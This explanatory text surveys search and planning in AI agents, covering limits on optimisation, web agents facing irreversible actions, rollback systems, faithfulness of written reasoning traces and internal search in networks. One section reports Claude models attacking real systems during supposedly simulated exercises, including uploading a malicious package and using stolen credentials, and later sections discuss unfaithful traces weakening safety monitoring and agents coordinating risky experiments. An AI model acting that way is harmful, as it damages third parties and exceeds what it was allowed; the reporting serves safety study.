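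Best-of-10 also makes no action more than ten times as likely. According to MIRI, quantilization is the optimal strategy under such a limit. The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution is fairly safe, and it weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If the agent picks from the top 10% separately at each of 20 steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Ranking whole 20-step plans keeps the limit at ten, but the agent has to sample and score complete plans.

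Labelling the planner's own plans helped most in the drawer task. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, labelled 250 pairs from those runs and retrained the scorer. For the same total of 500 labels, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the disagreement penalty raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. The method assumes that the labeller can judge unusual plans and that the retrained planner doesn't start making new mistakes. KataGo's developer also trained on positions from successful attacks, but new attackers still found ways to win.

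### When more search helps

There is a strong case for searching harder when the evaluator is accurate. In HalfCheetah, hard search with a perfect scorer earned more than twice the cloned policy's return. A* can search for as long as it needs with an admissible heuristic, because the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost and the cost of a finished plan is exact.

Learned evaluators can be good enough too. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search on the drawer task scored 948, above the cloned policy. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of them in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a special check of the top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help. That differs from the robot results, probably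 because Gui and colleagues measured accuracy on the same kind of answers that best-of-N chooses from.

More labels don't always fix the problem. With 2,000 labels on the plate task, hard search scored 319, compared with 977 for gentle search. On Hopper, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with a perfect scorer. The scorer correctly added up the reward for the next 20 steps, but in most runs the robot fell over later.

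## Exploring when actions cannot be undone

Bakshi and Bose's planner simulated its plans before moving the robot, so the plans it rejected did no harm. Classical expansion likewise assumes that trying an action in the model changes nothing in the world, and that the program can go back to any earlier state.

A delivery robot that compared its two routes by driving them would have to drive back to the start after trying the first. If it dropped the parcel down the lift shaft on that attempt, it could not try the delivery again by the second route.

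Many software agents lack a model of their surroundings good enough to search, so they explore by clicking real buttons and running real commands. Some of these actions are easy to reverse, but others are permanent.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. For example, an algorithm might test many settings for a neural network and keep the best. A control process follows a single path, where every choice counts and changes which choices remain. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets sensor readings along the way but flies only once. The two categories are clusters of examples and have no precise formal definition.

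An agent depends much more on judging its options correctly beforehand when it can try each one only once. Suppose it has five scripts that might repair a damaged database. One works, and the other four destroy the data. If the agent can run each script on a separate copy of the database and test the result reliably, it will always find the right one. If it has only the live database and picks at random, it succeeds 20% of the time. Even with an evaluator that raised this to 60%, it would still destroy the data 40% of the time.

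Trials can have lasting effects even when every option stays available. A shop that tests prices on real customers can change a price back, but it can't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. Demski counts such problems as control because each trial affects the world as well as providing information.

A chess program combines the two processes. It can't take back a move in a match, but it chooses each move by searching through simulated positions. According to Demski, putting search inside a controller is the best way known to make the controller powerful. However, the search picks the best action according to its model, and the result depends on the real environment. A web agent that runs a tree search by clicking has a different problem, because it uses a selection method on a site where some trials can't be undone.

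### Three substitutes for a simulator

An agent without an exact simulator can return to the start and repeat its steps, predict what its actions would do, or save a copy of the machine it is working on.

Koh and colleagues used the first method, reset and replay, on their copies of websites. This method is slow when the path is long or the software takes time to start. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed it for agents that fix software bugs using tree search. Each return to an earlier state took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating earlier actions took about half of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest. Searches averaged 27.8 returns, for a total of more than six and a half minutes per search.

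Replaying actions can also lead to a different state. A shop may have sold its last lamp since the first visit, so the same clicks produce a different page. If one of the repeated actions sends a message, every replay sends it again. An agent also can't reset a live shop that belongs to someone else.

A learned world model lets an agent search without taking real actions. A network predicts the state that each action would lead to, as in MuZero or RAP, and the agent searches through these predictions. This fails when the predictions are wrong, and on websites they are often guesses, because the agent sees the page but not the data on the server. For example, two booking pages may look identical, but cancelling gives a full refund on one and nothing on the other because of a deadline that neither page shows.

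An agent can limit ordinary prediction errors by taking one real action, looking at the result and planning again. This works if the agent can recover from the action. If the model predicts a full refund and the agent cancels a booking that is non-refundable, planning again won't bring the money back. Searching harder may make such mistakes more likely, since the search favours plans whose results the model overrates.

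The third substitute is a snapshot, a saved copy of the real machine. The agent runs its commands on actual software, so nobody has to predict their effects, and then restores the copy if the result is bad. But a snapshot covers only that machine, and sometimes only part of it, so it can't restore a supplier's server or remove a message from someone else's inbox.

### How WebOperator searches a website

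*WebOperator*, from December 2025, adapts best-first search to sites where some actions are permanent. It separates temporary state, which includes the scroll position, open menus and half-completed forms, from persistent state, which includes data on the server, cookies and other stored browser data. A safe action changes only temporary state, while a destructive action changes persistent state. "Destructive" means that the search cannot undo the action, so posting a comment counts as destructive even if the user asked for it.

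The search repeats these steps:

1. The language model proposes up to three actions for the current page. The program rejects those that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. The program flags actions that might be destructive, scores all the proposals and adds them to the frontier.
3. It picks the next action by its score, its type and the progress of the search so far. Early on, it prefers safe actions.
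4. If the action belongs to an earlier page, the program first tries to get back to that page.
5. It executes the action and checks whether it was in fact destructive.
6. If so, the program discards every earlier state and makes the current page the new root of the tree.

#### Detecting destructive actions

The check before execution is deliberately simple. It flags presses of the Enter key and button clicks, except clicks on buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh", and treats links as safe. After execution, the program checks the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something on the server.

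The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. The rest were false alarms, which made the search put off harmless actions. This figure doesn't measure how often the checks miss destructive actions, which is the more serious error. Some sites, for instance, cancel a subscription when the user follows an ordinary link. Both checks would miss such a click, the first because it is on a link and the second because it sends a GET request. Even when the second check works, it detects the change only after the agent has made it.

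#### A frontier of four actions

The frontier holds at most four actions. When it overflows, the program first removes actions on pages it can't reliably return to. It then keeps only the highest-scoring destructive action, merges equivalent safe actions and drops those with the lowest scores.

Keeping only one destructive action is reasonable because taking any of them resets the tree, but it makes the scores more important. Suppose the frontier contains orders for two different lamps, and the program scores the wrong lamp higher. It discards the right order and eventually places the wrong one. The model can propose the right lamp again from the new root, but only after the user has bought the wrong one.

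#### Going back in a second tab

To return to an earlier page, the program looks for the nearest checkpoint, a page that stays the same when refreshed and has a different address from the page before it. It opens that address in a second browser tab and repeats the remaining steps there, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it compares the page with the one it saw the first time. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the page in the main tab unchanged.

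This method is faster than starting from the beginning, and it catches many cases where replay would lead somewhere else. On a site that changes constantly, every attempt may fail, leaving the agent to follow a single path. The second tab also protects only the page, not the server, so if a repeated click deletes a file from the user's account, the file is gone. *WebOperator* describes this kind of backtracking as a backup for missed destructive actions. Backtracking this way can stop the search from relying on a page that no longer exists, but it can't reverse the action.

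#### Which parts helped

The full system solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks using GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain. With a budget of 5 steps instead of 20, the system solved 24.4% of the tasks. About 40% of the successful runs backtracked at least once, though fewer than 3% did so five times or more.

The researchers also added the components one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks. Each row below includes everything above it:

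| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action per step | 74 | 47.7% |
| Rejecting actions that can't work | 83 | 53.5% |
| Several varied proposals, with duplicates merged | 85 | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| Handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 80 | 51.6% |
| Choosing by action type and progress | 91 | 58.7% |
| Going back in a second tab | 93 | 60.0% |

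The agent solved five fewer tasks with plain tree search than without it. Handling destructive actions did not change the total, but the agent solved four more tasks on the forum site, where it can post and vote, and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only and has no destructive actions to handle, so chance or the new checkpoints may explain the loss there.

The biggest gain after that came from the rule for choosing the next action, which uses the destructive flags to decide what to postpone. So detection may have helped mainly by letting the search put permanent steps last. With only 155 tasks, differences of a few tasks are weak evidence. The table also counts only completed tasks, not unwanted changes made along the way, so it doesn't show that the full system is safer.

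### Snapshots fast enough for search

Software can directly save and restore the state of a machine that the agent's operator controls. Several systems from 2026 make this fast enough to use at every step of a search. They mostly rely on copy-on-write, which lets several versions of the state share data and copies a piece only when one version changes it.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that gives each attempt its own view of the files. The original files stay frozen while the attempts run. The first attempt to succeed commits its changes to the original files, which cancels the others, so the system never has to merge conflicting edits. BranchFS doesn't restore running programs. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux for that, but have not yet built it.

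Restoring only the files can leave a machine in an inconsistent state. For example, if a Python program has read a settings file and the agent then restores an older version of the file, the program still has the newer settings in memory. DeltaBox saves files and running programs together to avoid this. Dong and colleagues found that an average step changes about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the program at each checkpoint and resumes from a duplicate of that copy. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model, so saving causes no delay.

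In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a whole running container without administrator rights. They tested the method on chip-design software, which can hold tens of gigabytes in memory.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also reverses changes on remote services. It does this with compensating actions, which are new requests that cancel the effects of earlier ones. For a database, a program between the agent and the service saves the old contents of any row the agent is about to change, makes the change and records which rows it affected. If an agent raises a price from €40 to €60 and then to €75, a rollback restores €60 first and then €40. The system rejects any request it has no way to reverse. The prototype supports only SQL databases.

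These are the measured costs, which come from different machines and tasks:

| System | What it restores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | About 0.3 ms to start a branch, 0.3 ms to commit 1 KB of changes and 2.1 ms to commit 1 MB |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | 10.83 ms to save and 1.86 ms on average to restore |
| TimeTravelContainer | A running container | 1.03 s to copy, compared with 86.5 s for the earlier method |
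| Planarian | Files, running programs and database changes | Tasks take 1–3% longer |

At DeltaBox's speed, the 27.8 returns in an average search take about a twentieth of a second in total, instead of more than six and a half minutes, so time is no longer a strong reason to avoid backtracking on such a machine.

Being able to go back can help an agent a great deal. In a Mario game, an agent that used Planarian to return to earlier points scored 15 times as high within 100 steps as one that couldn't go back. In two other games, it scored 1.4 times as high. Planarian restores the game but leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the agent still knows what went wrong.

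Compensation works only if nobody else has acted on the change. If a customer buys the item at €75 before the rollback, the price returns to €40, but the customer has still paid €75. Planarian's guarantee therefore assumes that no one else is changing the data the agent uses. Parallel attempts cause a similar problem, because two copies of an agent would edit the same real database. Unless the database supports separate branches, Planarian blocks the new copy from accessing it.

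### Restoring the files after sending an email

Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, writes a quotation for €400 and emails it to a customer. It then notices that the price should have been €4,000 and restores the checkpoint. This removes the quotation from the disk, along with the local record of sent mail, but the customer still has the email.

If the rollback also restores the agent's context, the agent can't see that it has already sent a quotation. It may write a new one for €4,000 and send it as if it were the first. A more complete rollback can therefore make this mistake worse, because it removes the information the agent needs to apologise and explain.

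*AgentRewind* reduces this risk by having the agent summarize the failed attempt and adding the summary to the restored context. It also reloads the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it doesn't resend earlier emails. But the agent's summary may leave out the email sent during the failed attempt.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, instead use a record that the agent can't change. In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. If it relied only on the restored files, it could ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

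Their system keeps the approval and the payment in a separate log. When the restored agent asks for approval, the system recognises the request as the same action and reuses the earlier answer. The log has to record which requests refer to the same purchase, because the tool's name and the request's wording are not enough to identify it. Before allowing a restore, the system works out every way the task could still finish within the school's rules. It refuses if restoring would leave no safe way to reach a result the school still requires.

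A log can prevent a second mistake, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing actions until the agent commits to an attempt. This would work for the quotation, since the agent could find the wrong price while the email was still in the outbox. It wouldn't work for an email that asks the customer for a delivery address, because the agent needs the reply before it can continue. Any check on that email has to happen before the agent sends it.

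The agent could also send a correction, which is the closest thing to a compensating action here. But that would lead to a new state instead of restoring the old one, because the customer would have seen both prices and might insist on the lower one.

### Real attacks during simulated exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Each run involved a single model instance working on its own for 10 to 34 hours, so the incidents did not test tree search. They show what can happen when the people who set up an exercise are wrong about which actions are simulated and which are real.

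In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The same commands would have harmed nobody in a sealed exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

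A classical planner tries out actions in memory, but in these exercises the separation between trial and real action depended on a network setting that was wrong. The models noticed the error and stopped too rarely to serve as the safeguard. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

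## Search written out as text by a language model

A language model can write out a whole search as text, including the dead ends, before it gives an answer, rather than working inside a search program. The text looks much like a search program's log, but a reader can rely on it as they would on a log only if the model found its answer by the steps it wrote down.

### Turning a search into training text

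The first models of this kind learned from the records of conventional search programs. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, had A* print a line whenever it added a square of a maze to the frontier ("create") or expanded one ("close"). Each line gives the square's coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. This is the trace for a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

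| Line | What A* did |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Put the start in the frontier, at least 3 steps from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Expanded the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Added its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Expanded that square |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Added one way to continue, with a score of 2 + 1 = 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Added another with the same score |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Expanded the first of the two |
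| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Added the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Removed the goal from the frontier and stopped |

Four more lines then list the route. Lehnert and colleagues trained transformer networks from scratch to take a description of a maze and write out the search trace, followed by the route. On more than 90% of unseen mazes, the networks reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without a single wrong token. Larger networks trained only on the routes found optimal routes less often, even with ten times as many training examples.

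The researchers then shortened the searches by having a trained network write several traces for each training puzzle, keeping any that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan, and training the network on those. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of unseen puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A* program. The proof that A* returns an optimal plan depends on its rule for choosing the next node. Searchformer no longer follows that rule, so the only evidence that its plans are optimal comes from testing them.

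*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a varying target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3 and can reach only 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It goes back again and finds 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10. The training text includes all of these steps, even the failed ones.

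Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such searches with twelve strategies. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, yet a model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems. A model trained on only the correct steps for all 500,000 problems solved 25.73%. After further training with rewards for correct answers, the first model solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

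### Learning to backtrack from rewards

Later reasoning models learned to explore and backtrack without a search program to copy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early model of this type. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a fixed rule rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a flawed argument that ended in the right answer received the same reward as a sound one.

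Backtracking isn't always the best use of the extra text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of small model given the same amount of computation. One kind learned from depth-first search traces and wrote one long search per problem. The other learned only from correct solutions and wrote many short, independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

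The independent attempts did better in Countdown, and backtracking did better in Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three steps to solve, so a single attempt has few chances to go wrong. The Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells, and an attempt that can't backtrack has to fill all of them correctly.

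The backtracking model in Countdown had also copied the weaknesses of its training traces. The depth-first program that generated them solved 57% of problems, and making the model larger didn't help. When one step was left out of each written search, the model performed about as well as the independent attempts, which suggests that it could do that step without writing it down.

Training the models with rewards for correct answers removed the ceiling. This training used GRPO, the method mentioned earlier in connection with ProVer. Afterward, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of problems and no longer searched like the depth-first program. The other model got better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped little.

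### Correct routes after invalid traces

A trace in ordinary English is hard to check because people can disagree about what a sentence means. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by returning to mazes and A* traces. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. A program replayed every "create" and "close" line the models wrote and rejected any trace that, for example, entered a wall, expanded a square that wasn't in the frontier, or led to a different route from the one the model gave.

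The researchers also trained models on swapped traces. Each maze kept its correct route, but its trace came from another maze with a different start and goal. If a model needs the trace to work out the route, training on swapped traces should ruin its performance.

The table gives the percentage of correct routes, with a column for each model showing the mazes and text it was trained on. A number in brackets is the percentage of those correct routes that followed a valid trace. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first methods generate mazes without loops, while the caves and the mazes with random walls can contain them.

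| Test mazes | Wilson, routes only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
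| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

Even when the training traces were correct, up to a fifth of the correct routes came after an invalid trace. One badly formed line makes a whole trace invalid, and such lines were the most common first error, so an invalid trace might still describe most of a sound search. But in about 8% of all outputs from the Wilson model trained on correct traces, every step in the trace was legal and the final route was still not the one the trace led to.

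The models trained on swapped traces wrote out a search through some other maze and then gave the right route through the maze they were given, usually at least as often as the models trained on correct traces. So the text can't be a record of how they found the route. It must still have helped somehow, because the model trained on Wilson routes alone solved only 10% of Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra text may act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what it means to a reader.

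On harder mazes, a smaller share of the model's correct routes followed valid traces. In a separate experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the model solved 67.8% of new mazes of the difficulty it had trained on, and 87.9% of those correct routes followed valid traces. On mazes that required slightly longer searches than any in training, it solved 35.0%, and 61.7% of the correct routes followed valid traces. On the mazes with the longest searches, these figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

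#### The effect of reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO. For the Wilson model with correct traces, the share of correct routes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and around 98% of those still had valid traces. For the random-walls model, correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Before the extra training, 0.562 × 0.811 = 46% of all the random-walls model's outputs combined a correct route with a valid trace. Afterwards, only 0.891 × 0.434 = 39% did, so new correct answers with invalid traces explain only part of the fall in trace validity. The models with swapped traces also improved, from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and from 89.1% to 98.5% on random walls, but they never wrote a valid trace.

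#### The same test in school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test with computer-generated school mathematics problems, where a program can check each step. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. For models trained only on correct traces, just 0.5% of correct answers to 15-operation problems followed an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the grammar and arithmetic were correct and the only errors were wrong quantities, so checking the arithmetic alone would not have caught them.

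Swapped traces led to much worse results here than in the mazes, so the content of the trace clearly mattered in this task. On problems with 20 operations, the model with correct traces got 83.3% right, while the model with swapped traces got 16.5%, about the same as always answering zero. Even on problems of the trained length, the model with swapped traces did slightly worse than a model that wrote no trace.

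But the useful content didn't have to be readable. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of each training trace. The model learned to write scrambled text too, so no person could have followed that part of its reasoning. It still solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for the model without traces.

### Wandering instead of searching

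Reasoning models don't print A* operations, but researchers can ask them to use a fixed format for each step. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, did this with eight kinds of problem and compared the steps with correct ones. They call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a goal, and includes no state that it could have left out without losing a goal or a dead end. They found eight kinds of failure:

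| Class | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the limits of the problem | Using the same number twice in the Game of 24 |
| Invalid exploration | Skipping part of the search | Listing only some of the possible orderings |
| Invalid exploration | Backtracking to the wrong state | Resuming from the wrong branch, so that some orderings repeat and others are missing |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting a state | Trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 over and over |
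| Unnecessary exploration | Looping | Alternating between two failed ideas until the text limit |
| Evaluation error | Using an outdated state | Grouping a point that already belongs to another group |
| Evaluation error | Calculating wrongly | Making a mistake in a long division |
| Evaluation error | Concluding something else | Reporting only a few of the attempts made |

A conventional search program avoids several of these problems because it keeps a set of expanded states and a frontier, whereas a language model has to reread its own text.

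Lu and colleagues also explain why short tests can hide the problem. Suppose a model keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision. If there are m solutions at depth d, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the chance is 99% at depth 21, 55% at depth 51 and 6% at depth 101. A benchmark that stops at depth 21 would make this model look almost perfect. The formula assumes the solutions are independent, so it somewhat overestimates the chance when they share branches, because one missed branch can then remove several solutions.

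The researchers measured how much of a search space models cover by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. Coverage fell as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for smaller models. The best models in the test were OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from the first half of 2025. The required format may have limited their performance.

Tests from 2026 are less direct, but some find similar behaviour. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that alternated between trying new options and refining good ones consistently beat language models on interactive search tasks. The paper closely examined the behaviour of only one model, a small one from 2024, which often settled on an early peak and spent its remaining attempts nearby. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on physical tasks in which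 a robot has to search, inspect and test things. Most failures came from ending exploration too early, and only 19–23% from carrying out an action badly.

Models also differ in how much their scores drop when earlier findings are no longer in their context. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explored scenes through images and answered questions about them. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.776 when the evidence was still in its context and 0.258 when it wasn't, mostly because it then declined to answer. Claude Opus's score fell only from 0.872 to 0.832.

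### Frontier models as planners

The strongest models can still solve hard planning problems directly. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in the eight domains they had used to test model-written heuristics. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and had to write out a complete plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

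The researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with random letters. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes any help a model gets from words like "truck" and "drive".

| Planner or model | Tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
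| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 planning competition, so Gemini's result is strong evidence that a model can plan without an outside search program. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But Gemini's lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

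*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between domains and models. Claude 4.6 solved 97.9% of tasks in a travel domain but 56.1% in Logistics. On disguised Blocksworld tasks, Claude solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%.

#### Validation, cost and missing guarantees

Corrêa and colleagues counted a plan only if the validator VAL accepted it, so every plan in their totals is valid under the stated rules. The models alone don't guarantee valid plans, and even with VAL, a model's failure to produce a plan doesn't show that none exists.

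*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and two smaller models that included unsolvable tasks. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. These are old models without long reasoning, and newer ones may do much better, but even a model that was usually right about impossible tasks would not be proving them impossible.

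A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be optimal either. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

The models also use far more computation than the conventional planners, which ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a disguised task. For a problem already written in PDDL, it makes sense to try a conventional planner first.

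### What a written search can tell a reader

Suppose an external search program has planned the parcel delivery, and its log lists 8 minutes for the route through the hall and 9 for the lift. The program chose the hall because 8 is less than 9, and anyone can repeat the comparison. If a neural network supplied the scores, the log doesn't show why the network gave the hall a lower score, but it still shows which scores decided the choice.

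A language model might write that the lift takes 9 minutes and the hall takes 8, and then choose the hall. It may have chosen the hall because of that comparison, or because most routes in its training data went through halls, and it could have written the same sentence in either case. A model can also search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) found that a model which reasons only in its activations backtracked on 32% of questions.

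Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it is unwise to rely on written reasoning for safety monitoring in critical settings, and recommend checking the solutions independently. This is good advice where a sound validator exists. VAL, for example, can check a plan of 1,729 steps without using the reasoning that produced it.

Many decisions have no such validator, but written reasoning can still be informative. Gemini's reasoning on the disguised tasks showed that it had often recognised the original puzzle, for example by identifying Sokoban from its grid and pushing moves. This happened consistently in four of the eight domains. The model could hardly have named the puzzle without recognising it, so the text provided information that was missing from the finished plan.

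However, the text didn't show how much recognising a domain helped. Gemini solved seven fewer disguised tasks than ordinary ones in the four domains it recognised, and also seven fewer in the four it didn't.

Investigators have used written reasoning in a similar way after incidents. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation of a large group of interacting agents, whose raw traces indicated that agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments. An investigator can compare such passages with the commands the agents ran. Worrying passages are therefore a good reason to look further, although their absence is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

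The maze results also can't be applied directly to current models, because the small maze models had learned only mazes and wrote traces in a format the researchers imposed. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model about twenty times as large, on 50,000 mazes with the A* steps written as sentences. With correct traces, it solved 99.3% of depth-first mazes, and every correct route followed a valid trace. With swapped traces, it solved 76.6%, slightly fewer than the 78.2% it solved with no traces.

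Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main findings, but the results on this kind of maze suggest the opposite. Correct traces helped while swapped ones didn't, and every correct answer came with valid reasoning. On the cave mazes, which differed more from the training mazes, only 33.7% of the larger model's correct routes followed valid traces. The school mathematics models also became less reliable on unfamiliar problems. This matters for safety because people are most likely to consult a trace when an agent has done something unusual.

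One way to test a particular trace is to change a step and let the model continue from there. If we change the hall's time to 12 minutes and the model still chooses the hall, the written time probably didn't decide the route.

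## Search inside a neural network

A language model's written steps may not be the ones that produced its answer, and many networks write no steps. Researchers therefore also look for search in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The activations contain no labelled frontier or goal test, so researchers first have to decide what would count as search.

### What would count as search

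A network that searches has to represent future states or actions, compare alternatives by where they lead, and base its output partly on that comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) similarly defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

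Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot and drives it to the depot. The network may have stored that move for this situation during training. It may instead look ahead along a single line, representing the parcel pickup and the return through the hall without considering the lift. It searches only if it also represents the route by lift and the comparison between the two routes affects which way it goes. The robot drives to the depot in all three cases, so we can't tell which one applies from its behaviour.

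Researchers mainly use two tools to find out whether a neural network searches internally. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations. Activation patching means replacing some of the activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

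### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine trained in the style of AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone. One pass through its 15 layers produces a probability for every legal move. Without search, the network has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

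The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has a winning first move, a reply by the opponent and a follow-up, which they call the third move. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could test whether the square where the third move lands matters to the choice of the first. They found three lines of evidence that it does:

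- **Patching:** They altered each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied activations from the altered board into the original run. Doing this in layer 10, on the square where the third move lands, reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
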